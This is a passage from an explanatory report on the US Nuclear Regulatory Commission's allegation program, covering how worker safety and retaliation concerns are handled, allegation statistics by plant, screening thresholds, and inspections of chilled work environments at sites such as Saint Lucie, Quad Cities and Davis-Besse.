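- the allegation is against senior managers, or against the people who would normally receive the letter;
- the information came from a government agency that doesn't want it released.

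An overriding safety issue takes precedence over all of these conditions. Otherwise, staff should try to tell the worker before sending a request, and the board considers her view.

After a panel discussion in February 2009, POGO, a watchdog group, urged the NRC to stop referring "as many allegations as possible to the licensee" and to refer as few as it could. The current policy is worded more cautiously but still favours referral to the company. POGO is right about concerns like Lena's bolts. Its rule would make less sense for a fault that dozens of people pass every day, because asking the company about it reveals little about who reported it and may get it repaired sooner.

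Lena's board can handle her two concerns differently. It sends the company a request about the sealant, because anyone with access to the warehouse could have noticed it, and it has an inspector look at the bolts. Going straight to one fuel line support would reveal nearly as much as a letter, so the inspector examines both generators and asks for records of several other repairs. His report can describe the fault without mentioning an allegation. The NRC needs a senior official's approval before it tells a company that an inspection is related to an allegation.

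The NRC expects the company to have qualified and independent reviewers investigate the sealant, and to justify its choice of samples, the number of people it interviewed and the questions it asked. NRC staff should then verify part of the answer, for example by checking a document the company cites or asking further questions. If the review was not thorough, they can ask for more work or inspect the matter themselves. Without this check, the NRC's reply to the worker might only repeat her employer's conclusion.

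### The answer to the worker

Within 30 days of her call, Lena should get a letter restating her concerns, so she can correct anything the NRC has misunderstood. If the work takes a long time, the agency normally updates her at least every 180 days. The board also reviews most allegations still open after six months, and then again about every four months. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC's goal is to resolve allegations within 180 days.

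Suppose the inspector finds a cracked bracket that lets the fuel line vibrate and work the bolts loose. The NRC substantiates that concern. The company also confirms that the warehouse held expired sealant, as Lena reported, but the sealant was in a bin awaiting disposal. The NRC doesn't substantiate the sealant concern because the plant handled it properly, though the closure letter should acknowledge that Lena was right that expired sealant was there. The NRC can also close a concern because it has too little information to reach a conclusion.

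An allegation stays open until staff have closed every concern in it and sent a letter to the worker, if they know who she is and she wants one. The letter explains how they checked each concern and what they concluded, although it may say very little on security matters. If Lena thinks the answer is wrong, she can write back, and the board has to meet again. She should normally get a reply within 30 days. Her objection gets a real second review, but from the same office that closed her allegation.

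### Lena loses her post

On 10 March, a week after the call, Lena's supervisor moves her from the generators to the tool room at the same pay. He tells her he is tired of her reports.

Lena could have asked the NRC to step in earlier. If a worker reasonably fears retaliation and is willing to be identified to the company, the agency can tell senior managers that it knows about her fear and will be watching. This can deter a manager who hasn't retaliated yet. But the worker has to give up her anonymity before anything has happened to her, and Lena wasn't ready to do that.

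She now needs a prima facie showing, meaning facts that would reasonably suggest retaliation if true. She doesn't have to prove them at this stage. The test has four parts.

| What the facts must indicate | What Lena can offer |
|---|---|
| She engaged in protected activity | Two reports inside the company and a call to the NRC |
| Her employer took an adverse action against her | A move to a less desirable job |
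| The people responsible knew about the activity | Her supervisor had read both reports |
| The activity was at least part of the reason | His remark, and a transfer soon after her second report |

The test lets the NRC set aside ordinary workplace disputes before it assigns an investigator. But it is hard for workers to meet, because the employer holds most of the evidence about what managers knew and why they acted. Without the supervisor's remark, Lena would have little evidence beyond the timing for the last part of the test. A colleague who saw what happened can't bring the claim for her, because the NRC doesn't treat third-party claims of discrimination as allegations.

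For her retaliation claim, Lena also has to let the company know that she has complained, because the NRC normally doesn't investigate discrimination if the worker wants her name kept confidential (NRC, 2023). Once the company learns that she contacted the NRC, it may guess why an inspector spent so long with the generators. Protecting her identity on the technical concern was still worthwhile, but the retaliation claim may undo that protection.

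### Mediation before investigation

If the board and its lawyers decide that Lena has made the showing, the NRC first offers her mediation with the company, with few exceptions. A neutral mediator tries to help them reach a settlement, and either can withdraw.

For Lena, a settlement could mean getting her old job back without waiting for an investigation. The NRC also believes early mediation can limit the damage a dispute does to the wider work environment. But if she settles, the agency won't investigate the transfer or penalize anyone for it. Its lawyers check only that the agreement doesn't restrict her from raising concerns in the future. The other mechanics may never find out whether the supervisor broke the law. The company's confidential settlement with the cooling-system engineer at Millstone left his colleagues in the same position.

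If Lena doesn't respond to the offer, the board considers closing her claim. If she tries mediation and it fails, the coordinator asks her to confirm that she still wants an investigation. The question is reasonable because the case depends on her cooperation, but it also gives a tired claimant another chance to drop her claim.

### Investigators and the Labor Department

If the company offers Lena a transfer to another crew and she refuses, her claim goes to the Office of Investigations, which employs federal criminal investigators. They do a preliminary review during the first 90 days and set a completion date if they continue. If they substantiate the claim, they inform the Justice Department, which can consider prosecuting. The NRC can also take its own enforcement action, usually after meeting the company or after separate mediation over the penalty.

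Lena has to go to the Labor Department to get her job back, because the NRC's process doesn't do that. She has to file a written section 211 claim by 6 September, 180 days after the transfer. The NRC's mediation doesn't extend that deadline, so a worker who waits to see how the talks go can miss it.

Lena can pursue both cases at once, and she has good reason to, because the NRC's investigators collect evidence she could hardly get on her own. If they finish first, the NRC tells both sides in the Labor Department case what they concluded. The drawback is that she has to keep up with two agencies while still working for the company.

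### Outcomes for 2024

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The number of individual concerns fell by 12 percent. Staff substantiated 18 percent of reactor allegations, the lowest rate in five years, down from a five-year high of 26 percent in 2023. For facilities that handle nuclear materials, the rate was 39 percent, though some concerns were still open.

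Discrimination was the largest category of concern at reactors. Of these concerns, 41 percent met the prima facie test, up from 39 percent the year before. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any discrimination concern from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The agency offered mediation 18 times during 2024, and eight of the offers led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025 one of those cases, which involved an allegation from before 2024, had settled, and two were still in progress. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

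According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the office closed 62 investigations from October 2024 to September 2025, 25 of them into discrimination. The number of new discrimination cases has more than doubled since 2021.

| Fiscal year | Discrimination investigations opened | Discrimination investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 16 |
| 2022 | 10 | 12 |
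| 2023 | 16 | 8 |
| 2024 | 19 | 18 |
| 2025 | 23 | 25 |

### Weak claims or worn-out claimants?

One explanation for the low rates is that most claims are weak. The prima facie test results give this some support, because 59 percent of reactor discrimination concerns failed even though the test requires only suggestive facts, not proof. The NRC may also write to a company after the Labor Department or a court finds that the company has discriminated, and the NRC sent no such letters in 2024. This is only slight evidence that most claims are weak, since the NRC doesn't have to write and those cases can take a long time.

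The 18 percent figure is weaker evidence about workers' honesty than it seems. As the example of Lena's sealant shows, a worker can be right about the facts and still have an unsubstantiated concern. Some allegations also don't come from workers. Companies reported 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, usually after discovering that one of their own people might have broken a rule on purpose. The higher rate for materials facilities shows that the NRC can substantiate a large share of allegations, but the allegations in that category include matters such as internet sales of radioactive products, which are probably easier to confirm than a manager's motives.

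The other explanation is that the process wears people out. A claimant has to reveal her identity to the employer, answer the mediation offer, confirm that she wants an investigation and file separately with the Labor Department. The investigation can take up to a year. The NRC reported that 26 percent of the 2024 claims that met the prima facie test had already closed. In 83 percent of those, the worker had turned down mediation or an investigation and withdrawn. So roughly one in five claims that passed the test had ended in withdrawal. The NRC gives no raw numbers here, but the percentages would match six closed claims out of 23, five of them withdrawals.

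No claims had been substantiated by April 2025, mostly because the count was taken early, when hardly any of the claims that passed the test had reached a decision on the evidence. The lack of substantiated claims therefore can't show that the claims were false. The withdrawals also don't prove that workers gave up from exhaustion. A worker might withdraw because she has found another job, the company has quietly fixed the problem, or she has realized that her case is weak.

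Investigators opened 79 discrimination cases over the five years and closed 79, and they finished every investigation they closed in fiscal 2025 within 12 months. This suggests that a growing backlog is not to blame. Still, a year is a long time for an employee to work for a manager they have accused of retaliation.

The Saint Lucie plant in Florida doesn't fit either explanation well. Company employees there sent the NRC six discrimination concerns in 2024, three of them about the operations department. The agency closed all six without substantiating any, and a third of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. Yet an NRC inspection that year confirmed that the operations department had a chilled work environment. The workers were right that something was wrong, but nobody established illegal retaliation against any of them, and the prima facie test isn't designed to detect that kind of problem.

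Many of the concerns that fail the prima facie test probably fail because the claims are weak. Among those that pass, the bigger worry is that workers drop out of the process. The NRC could test this by asking workers why they withdraw and by publishing how many completed discrimination investigations substantiate the claim. Its annual report on investigations gives the number of discrimination cases opened and closed but not the number substantiated, and none of the five significant cases it describes is about discrimination.

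## Reading allegation counts site by site

Workers at Saint Lucie sent the NRC 20 allegations in 2024, up from four in 2023. The typical plant had three. The NRC compares these counts every year to decide which workplaces to examine more closely, because a large number may mean that workers have stopped trusting their company. It may also mean that they aren't afraid to speak. A small number is harder to interpret, because the plant may have few problems or its workers may be too afraid to report them.

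### Monthly tables and a yearly report

The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* page links to six tables, which the agency updates by the 15th of each month. One covers every allegation from outside the NRC. The other five cover subsets: allegations from onsite sources, discrimination allegations, open allegations, allegations the NRC has substantiated, and allegations it has substantiated and followed with a regulatory response.

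The agency also publishes a yearly trends report, in which staff review five years of data and explain which sites they studied and why. The report for 2024 is the latest on the NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page, which the agency last updated in July 2025. For 2025, readers have to use the monthly tables instead.

The NRC uses only onsite counts to judge a work environment. These include allegations from current and former employees of the plant and its contractors, and from anonymous callers, whom the NRC assumes to be insiders. They exclude allegations from private citizens, the NRC's own inspectors, and companies that report possible wrongdoing by their own staff. A worker who phones the NRC could usually have used the company's own channels, so the call may be a sign of reluctance to use them, which a call from a neighbour without access to those channels would not be. The distinction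 sometimes matters. For example, the Farley plant had nine allegations in 2023 according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, but only five came from onsite sources.

The tables count allegations, not the separate concerns within them. The numbers can change after publication. The November 2025 edition of the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists nine allegations for the Columbia plant in 2025, while later editions list eight. Occasionally an entry looks like a typing error. The May 2026 edition lists one allegation for the River Bend plant in 2023, while the January and June editions list ten.

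The NRC doesn't publish allegation counts by site for contractors or for most companies that handle nuclear materials, because an employer with a small workforce could work out who had complained.

### A long fall, then a reversal

Allegations rose in fiscal 1996 and 1997, when Millstone was in the news, and then dropped 24 percent in fiscal 1998, according to the NRC. They changed much less over the next few years. They began to fall again in 2015 and continued falling until 2021, when the trend reversed. From 2020 to 2024 the NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year. The totals for 2023 and 2024 were near the top of that range, at about the level of 2018.

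The NRC took the first decline as good news. *Status of Allegation Program* (Baker, 2002), the agency's report on fiscal 2001, credited NRC pressure on companies and the industry's efforts to build better work environments. Edward Baker, who ran the allegation program, believed that companies had used the published counts to find out why employees were taking concerns outside the company, and that more employees were using internal channels as a result. The trend later reversed, but the agency still concluded in its 2024 report that workers were, overall, willing to raise safety concerns.

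Both conclusions could be right, and the later one also draws on inspections. But if the national total can either rise or fall while workplaces are healthy, it is poor evidence about them. Outside events also affect the total. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, guards at many plants raised security concerns. About three quarters of the 28 onsite allegations from Indian Point in 2002 were about security, according to the NRC's *Status of Allegation Program* for that year. In the same year, the end of a union dispute at one site helped reduce the number of concerns from the NRC's southeastern region.

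A steady total can also hide large local changes. The number of reactor allegations barely changed in 2024, but it rose 120 percent in the Midwest, partly because of the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. Total allegations fell 57 percent in the NRC's western region.

The operating sites in the May 2026 table had a total of 159 onsite allegations in 2024 and 133 in 2025. Saint Lucie and Quad Cities account for the entire difference. All the other sites together had 128 in each year, so the 2025 decline is not evidence of an industry-wide change.

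### The screening rule in 2024

Larger workforces tend to produce more allegations, and the NRC doesn't want to review the biggest plants every year just because they are big. It therefore compares each site's onsite count with the median across sites, which was three in 2024, and sets a higher threshold for reviewing larger sites.

| Size of site | Multiple of the median | Threshold in 2024 | Smallest count above it |
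|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

Saint Lucie and Quad Cities each have two reactors, so their threshold was 9. With 20 and 11 allegations, they were the only sites the NRC selected for review. The NRC did not select Sequoyah, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee with eight allegations, even though its count had doubled from four in 2023.

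Sequoyah would have qualified under the rule the NRC used in 2001 and 2002, which selected any site with more than three times the median count, or more than twice the median if its count had risen by at least half in a year. That rule did not adjust for size. The current rule is fairer to large plants, but it has no test for sudden change, which may be the more useful warning.

The result also depends on how the NRC treats sites with no allegations. Its median of three matches the published site counts only if those sites are left out. If they are included, the median drops to two, and the thresholds fall to 4.5, 6 and 9, depending on the number of reactors at a site. Four more plants would then have qualified for review: Sequoyah with eight allegations, Harris with six, and Columbia and Davis-Besse with five each.

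### The same rule in 2025

In the May 2026 table, the median for 2025 is two allegations per site, whether or not sites with none are counted. The thresholds are again 4.5, 6 and 9. Five sites exceed their threshold if it depends on the number of reactors at the site. These figures are calculated from the NRC's table and are not the results of the agency's own screening.

| Site | Reactors | Onsite allegations, 2024 | Onsite allegations, 2025 | Threshold, 2025 |
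|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Palisades | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Wolf Creek | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| River Bend | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Hatch | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Salem and Hope Creek, a three-reactor site in New Jersey, had 6 allegations, below its threshold of 9. Sequoyah had 5, below its threshold of 6.

Palisades, in Michigan, is the most interesting of the five because whether it exceeded the NRC's threshold may depend on how many people were working there. The plant regained operational status in 2025 but had yet to restart when the NRC issued its annual performance letters, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC's January 2026 edition lists nine allegations for 2025, and the May edition lists eight. Either number exceeds both the threshold for a one-reactor site and the threshold of 6 for a workforce of 800 to 1,000.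 But if the restart work had brought more than 1,000 people to the site and the NRC went by headcount, the threshold would be 9, which neither number exceeds. The agency says it takes temporary increases in staff into account, but the tables don't include headcounts, so an outsider can't check whether the higher threshold applied.

Palisades had three more allegations by May 2026 and six by June, according to the NRC's June edition. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* shows that five of the plant's allegations were still open in June.

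River Bend and Hatch are weaker candidates. If one site with two allegations had received a third, the median among sites with any allegations would have been 2.5, and both plants would have fallen below their thresholds. River Bend's count could also be chance. If allegations arrive independently at an average of two a year, a site will get five or more in about one year out of 19. With more than 50 sites in the table, a few will cross a threshold that low by chance. Chance is a far less plausible explanation for Saint Lucie's 20 allegations.

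### Why silence never triggers a review

The rule has only an upper threshold, set as a multiple of the median, so a site with no allegations never qualifies for review on its count, however long it goes without one. The tables also make such sites hard to notice, because the NRC lists a site only if it received allegations in the category. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, doesn't appear in the onsite table for January 2022 to June 2026. It received one onsite allegation between January 2020 and June 2026, in 2021, while a site averaging two a year would have received 13 over the same period.

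Seabrook's low allegation count is hard to attribute to chance. Its workers may have a responsive employer, but the count doesn't show whether that is the reason, and the screening rule gives the NRC no reason to find out.

The thresholds also rise and fall with the industry median. If workers at every plant became half as willing to contact the NRC, each site's count would fall by about half, and so would the median. The same sites would stand out as before, and the rule would not detect that workers across the industry had become more reluctant to speak. A lower median does make the rule more sensitive to an unusually high count, which is why five sites qualify in 2025 despite fewer allegations overall than in 2024.

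Adding a lower threshold would be difficult. About a dozen sites had no onsite allegations in 2025. At an average of two a year, chance alone would leave seven or eight of 55 sites with none, so most reviews based on a single year without allegations would waste inspectors' time. A threshold based on four or five years would be more sensible, because a long run of zeros is much less likely to occur by chance. It would still select some well-run plants, but a few extra interviews there would be worthwhile to find one where people had given up raising concerns.

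Besides applying the rule, NRC staff can review any site when inspection findings or the content of its allegations give them cause, and routine inspections include interviews with workers. Inspectors therefore still visit a plant with few or no allegations, but a low count doesn't prompt an extra visit.

### Rival explanations for the same number

The NRC worries mainly that a high allegation count may mean workers distrust the company's own channels for raising concerns, and that a low count may mean they are afraid to report. Either count can also have an innocent explanation, and other evidence can help to show which explanation is right.

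| Onsite count | Possible explanation | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Workers distrust internal channels | The company hears little about matters that reach the NRC |
| High | Workers speak freely everywhere | Internal reports rise as well |
| High | More people or more faults on site | An outage, construction work, or many substantiated allegations |
| Low | Few problems | Inspectors find little that workers hadn't reported |
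| Low | Internal channels work | Many internal reports, with prompt answers |
| Low | Fear or resignation | Few internal reports, and inspectors find faults nobody wrote up |

Several of these can be true at once, as they were at Millstone, where distrust produced about 50 allegations a year while many employees kept quiet.

The two sites the NRC selected for 2024 show why the internal figures matter. At Quad Cities, the agency and the company's concerns program both noticed more concerns from the health physics department, which handles radiation protection. The concerns program also received more nuclear safety concerns to investigate than in 2023. One would expect this if people were speaking up through every channel. Only one allegation claimed a chilled environment, and it was anonymous and too vague to evaluate. Inspectors later judged the environment adequate.

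At Saint Lucie, the NRC and the company both saw an increase in concerns from the operations department. Six discrimination concerns reached the NRC, but none reached the company. The NRC also received ten concerns about a chilling effect, nine of them from the company's own employees. The subject and source of these allegations pointed to the chilled department more clearly than their number did.

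At River Bend, a high allegation count reflected real faults. The plant had ten allegations in 2023, and the NRC substantiated at least one concern in eight of them, a much higher share than usual, according to the agency's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*. These figures don't explain why the workers went to the NRC instead of their managers.

The counts for four sites since 2020 show how abruptly such episodes can begin and end.

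| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 24 | 38 | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Allegations at Watts Bar, in Tennessee, had already dropped from 29 in 2018 to 21 in 2019, according to an NRC edition covering those years. The count nearly doubled again in 2023 before falling.

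### Saint Lucie after 2024

Saint Lucie's allegation count fell by 90 percent in 2025. The encouraging explanation is that the company fixed the problems in its operations department and staff went back to raising concerns with their supervisors. NRC inspectors who interviewed staff in March 2025 found no new problems, which supports this explanation.

But the drop alone is equally consistent with a worse explanation. None of the discrimination concerns from 2024 succeeded, so colleagues could have concluded that contacting the NRC achieves nothing, or the most outspoken people could have left. Part of the drop may also be unrelated to attitudes, because contractors made about a fifth of the 2024 allegations, mostly during outages, when more of them were on site.

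Saint Lucie had between two and five allegations a year from 2020 to 2023, so two a year is also normal there. But workers were already complaining of a chilling effect in the first quarter of 2024, so the problem had probably started earlier, while the count was still normal. A return to that level therefore can't show that the problem has gone.

The NRC has faced this question at the same plant before. Saint Lucie had 64 onsite allegations in 1997, nine in 2000 and 27 in 2001. Some people who contacted the agency in 2001 were reluctant to use the corrective action program because they thought supervisors discouraged it as extra work. The company coached its supervisors and trained staff to use the program. The NRC received no more allegations on the subject in the last three months of the year, and Baker concluded that the company's actions appeared to have worked. Three months without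 such allegations is weak evidence, although the plant's total fell to 11 in 2002.

Recovery is still the more likely explanation for 2025, but the case for it rests on the interviews. The company's internal records would be a better test than another year of NRC counts. If operators are writing up more problems and going to the company's concerns office more often while fewer call the NRC, they have probably regained some trust. If problem reports, internal concerns and calls to the NRC have all fallen, inspectors should be worried.

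### Vogtle during construction

According to a 2023 NRC edition, the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 12 onsite allegations in 2019 and 38 in 2021. The counts for 2020, 2021 and 2022 were all well above 13.5, the highest threshold in the 2024 rule. The count then fell from 28 to five in a single year.

The NRC dates the start of operations at Unit 3 to August 2022 and at Unit 4 to July 2023. As construction ended, the builders left, so fewer people remained who might make allegations. The drop should not be attributed to better management or to fear of raising concerns.

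Baker described a similar pattern at plants that had been through long shutdowns, such as D.C. Cook in Michigan. Allegations rise as work and staffing increase, and rise further when the company announces job cuts near the restart. They usually peak several months after the reactor starts up and then decline. Cook's onsite count rose from five in 1997 to 22 in 2000, then fell to 12 in 2001. Vogtle's allegations peaked earlier, in the year before Unit 3 started, but the broad link with staffing is similar.

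Many of the Vogtle allegations also had some merit. Onsite sources made 90 allegations from 2020 to 2022, and the NRC substantiated at least one concern in 28 allegations from the same period. The comparison is approximate because the 28 can include allegations from people outside the plant, but it suggests that around three in ten had merit and that the high count wasn't just due to a large workforce with grievances.

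None of this shows whether an individual Vogtle worker was more or less willing to speak up than one elsewhere. To show that, the NRC would have to publish allegations per thousand workers, ideally monthly, because a construction site's workforce can grow or shrink substantially within a year. Without a headcount, readers can't tell whether 38 allegations came from a healthy site with many workers or a troubled one with far fewer.

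### Davis-Besse before and after March 2002

Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant in Ohio, is the strongest evidence against treating a low count as good news. In March 2002, plant staff discovered serious damage to the reactor vessel head, the lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had corroded it. These are the plant's onsite allegation counts for the years around the discovery.

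| 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 27 |

Davis-Besse did not stand out in the first five figures. Its count for 2001 was below the national median of three, and it was not among the ten sites that Baker's report of 7 March 2002 singled out for closer study.

The low count clearly didn't mean that the plant had few problems. Effective internal channels probably don't explain it either. After the shutdown, according to the NRC, the company's own analyses found weaknesses in its safety culture and found that employees lacked confidence in its concerns program. The agency also cited a low-severity violation over an act of discrimination at the plant in 2001.

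That leaves fear or resignation as a plausible explanation, but it isn't proven. Some employees may not have known about the corrosion, or may have trusted managers who told them it was under control. Others may have spoken up inside the company without calling the NRC. The Blade's *Engineer says utility ignored rust* (2003) reports the claims of an engineer whom the company had fired. He said that he had urged it to clean the reactor head almost from the day it hired him in 1999, and that it had known about the leaking acid since at least 1998. These are accusations from one side of an employment dispute. If they are true, the company was warned internally during the years when the NRC was hearing almost nothing from the plant.

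It would also be unfair to say that the NRC should have recognized the danger from the count. Davis-Besse was one of eight operating sites with no onsite allegations in 2000, and nothing in the figures distinguished it from the other seven.

After the discovery, the count rose to 27. Fourteen of these allegations were about discrimination, but ten of those failed the prima facie test and four were still under investigation at the start of 2003. Concerns about engineering and radiation protection also increased, which the NRC attributed to the attention on the reactor head. People may have felt safer speaking once the company's failings were public, or they may have decided that the concerns program was useless and gone straight to the regulator. The count reached the level that triggers a review only after the damage was discovered. By then the reactor was shut down, and the company had agreed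 not to restart it without the NRC's permission.

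## Confirming that a workplace is chilled, and acting on it

Allegation counts can help the NRC decide where to look, but they can't show that workers have become reluctant to raise concerns. Inspectors have to talk to workers to establish that, and the result depends heavily on which workers they choose. At Saint Lucie in 2024, the NRC found a healthy environment in four departments and a chilled one in another.

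### Routine inspections and special follow-ups

The first evidence usually comes from the routine problem identification and resolution inspection, in which the NRC checks whether a company finds and fixes its own faults. Inspectors read records from the corrective action program and ask workers whether they feel free to raise concerns. The work environment is only one part of the inspection, so they may interview few people.

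If the NRC has doubts about a plant's safety-conscious work environment, it can send a team under Inspection Procedure (IP) 93100. It did so in 2026 at Palisades, which Holtec International is trying to restart. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the NRC's letter reporting the results, states that the agency acted on information from its routine inspections and "other avenues". Those may include allegations, since Palisades had an unusually high number of them in 2025.

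Three inspectors, including the manager of the NRC's safety culture program, carried out the work between 20 July and 3 September. They read documents, watched people at work and interviewed staff. Their purpose was to find out how a group of employees behaved and why, not whether a manager had punished a particular person. The Office of Investigations handles retaliation claims separately, although its investigators sometimes come across a chilled environment while examining such a claim.

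### Questions about each channel

An inspector might ask a reactor operator what he would do if his shift manager wanted to continue a test that the operator thought was unsafe. Would he object? If the manager overruled him, would he write a report in the corrective action program, go to the employee concerns program (ECP) or call the NRC? Has he seen anyone suffer for doing any of these things? This interview is invented, but the NRC's published findings do describe which channels people would use for a nuclear safety concern, which they would avoid, and whether they fear retaliation.

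The reasons for avoiding a channel matter as much as the number of people who avoid it. An operator may stay away from the ECP because his supervisor has always dealt with his concerns, or because he thinks the office will give his name to his manager. The second reason is a problem for the company even if he has never needed the ECP. Inspectors also have to find out whether the distrust is limited to one person who had a bad experience or shared by a whole crew.

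The NRC's definition of a chilled work environment doesn't specify what percentage of employees must be affected. The Palisades letter refers only to an environment that inhibits "the willingness of a group of employees" to report concerns, so inspectors have to use judgement. A fixed cutoff would work badly in a department of eight, where one or two answers could change the result. But without a cutoff, outsiders can't easily tell whether the NRC applies the same standard at every plant.

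Each way of gathering answers also has a weakness. In a private interview, the inspector can ask for an example and follow it up, but interviews cover fewer people than focus groups in the same time. A focus group can reveal that employees share an experience, but a frightened employee may stay quiet in front of colleagues. A survey can reach everyone and protect their anonymity, but the inspector can't ask respondents what they meant.

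Inspectors can check all three against records. If a department's staff say they report everything but almost nothing appears in its ECP file or problem reports, inspectors have a reason to ask more questions. At Palisades, the NRC found that the corrective action program, the ECP and other sources already contained information that could have alerted managers to the problem. Managers had taken some action, but it had not worked.

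### Twelve interviews, then 75

The NRC completed a routine inspection at Saint Lucie on 28 June 2024. The team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Separately, an NRC safety culture assessor led an evaluation of the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. After about 75 interviews, the evaluators concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment, in which most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command.

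The table compares these inspections with two later ones, using figures from the NRC.

| Inspection | People heard | Departments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie, June 2024 | 12 | Engineering, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection | Healthy |
| Saint Lucie, focused evaluation, 2024 | About 75 | Operations | Chilled |
| Quad Cities, late 2024 | 179 | Operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance, security | Adequate |
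| Saint Lucie, March 2025 | 29 | Mostly operations | No new problems |

The first two results don't contradict each other, because the inspectors asked different people. The 12 interviews may have described those four departments accurately, but it would have been a mistake to generalize from them to the whole plant, even after another hundred interviews in the same departments.

The sample was also thin in the departments it did cover, with 12 people across four departments, or an average of three each. If a quarter of the staff in one department were afraid to speak, three random interviews there would miss all the frightened people about 42 percent of the time. If a quarter of the whole workforce were afraid, with the fear spread evenly, 12 random interviews would miss them all only about 3 percent of the time. A small sample can therefore rule out widespread fear fairly well, but not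 fear concentrated in one department. These figures assume that frightened people tell the inspector the truth.

The NRC should have interviewed more people in Saint Lucie's chemistry department. A fifth of the concerns it received about the plant that year related to chemistry, yet inspectors probably spoke to only a few people there. The allegations had pointed even more strongly to operations, which the NRC did examine closely. When confirming a chill, inspectors can best use allegations to choose which department to visit, and then use interviews to establish how far the problem extends.

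Most of the people in the 12 interviews were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the ECP. The NRC still judged their environment healthy, which is defensible because they felt free to raise concerns in other ways. But most operators at the same plant would not go to their managers. If the operators were also hesitant to use the ECP, they had neither a usable ordinary channel for raising concerns nor a usable backup.

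### 179 people at Quad Cities

At Quad Cities, the NRC held interviews and focus groups with 179 people in five departments, including first-line supervisors. It also interviewed those departments' managers and the head of the ECP. It concluded that the environment was adequate and that workers were comfortable raising concerns.

The average of 36 people per department makes this a far better test than the 12 interviews at Saint Lucie. If one in ten people in a department were afraid, a random sample of 36 would miss them all only about 2 percent of the time. The inspectors also included operations and security, and security concerns had been more common than others at Quad Cities in the first and last quarters of the year.

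The NRC had already inspected Quad Cities under IP 93100 in August 2023, and in 2024 it found that the company had dealt with the problems identified then. This makes the favourable result more convincing than one from a first visit, because inspectors could ask about particular weaknesses as well as general attitudes.

The NRC doesn't say how many of the 179 people interviewed spoke privately and how many in groups, or whether they included contractors, who made 18 percent of the plant's allegations in 2024. The word "adequate" also allows for a few people who would still rather keep quiet. But the interviews make it much more likely that the high allegation count at Quad Cities came from people who were willing to speak.

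### Four formal responses

Once the NRC suspects or confirms a chill, it can respond in four main ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | When the NRC uses it | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Another authority finds discrimination, or NRC staff see signs of a chill | It explains what it has done or plans to do |
| Chilling effect letter | The NRC concludes that the environment is chilled and needs correction | It assesses the environment and reports on its plans |
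| Confirmatory order | The company agrees to specific measures | The measures become legally binding |
| Civil penalty | The company violates a requirement, such as the ban on retaliation | It faces a fine |

The NRC can request information from a company without having reached a conclusion. After the Labor Department finds discrimination, for example, the NRC may ask what the company is doing to keep the case from frightening other workers. If the case is widely known, the agency can make its request public so that employees know it is paying attention. A chilling effect letter, by contrast, states a conclusion. The guidance for writing these letters is in the NRC's *Allegation Manual*. The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024.

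The NRC can't simply escalate its response if a company makes no progress. Because no regulation requires a good work environment, the agency can fine a company only for some other violation, such as the retaliation against Adam McNiece at Millstone. A confirmatory order needs the company's consent and usually comes out of a settlement over an apparent violation. Once the order is in place, the NRC can penalize the company for breaking the promises in it. But if managers have silenced a department without breaking a rule, the chilling effect letter may be the strongest ordinary response the NRC has.

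A fine can also leave a workplace chilled. It punishes the company for what it did to one person, and colleagues may take some comfort from that, but it does not make their supervisor listen to them. With a letter, the regulator asks the company to deal with the environment directly, but the company can answer on time and in full without convincing its workers of anything.

### A letter to a research reactor

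The NRC (2001) sent a chilling effect letter to the University of Missouri-Columbia, which runs a research reactor, after a senior scientist there claimed that managers had discriminated against them for raising safety concerns. Investigators did not substantiate the claim and found no violations. But they did substantiate an anonymous allegation that managers had created a chilling effect, in which staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation.

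The NRC had already cited the university in September 1994 for discriminating against two employees who had raised concerns. The university's own investigations then found that fear of retaliation was keeping others from doing the same, and it took several corrective measures. Six years later, the new investigation raised doubts about whether those measures had a lasting effect.

The letter gave the university 60 days to state in writing and under oath whether employees felt free to report problems and whether the earlier repairs were still working. The university could base its first answer on a review by people whose normal duties did not involve the reactor, and it could have more time if an independent review needed it. The NRC also asked the university to present the results at a public meeting.

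The second question is more useful, because without it the university could have described new measures and not explained why the old ones had failed. The NRC also cited its statutory powers and required an answer under oath. In its 2026 letter to Palisades, by contrast, the NRC "requests" a plan and does not ask for it under oath. Chilling effect letters can therefore carry legal force, but not all of them do.

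### Saint Lucie without a letter, Watts Bar with one

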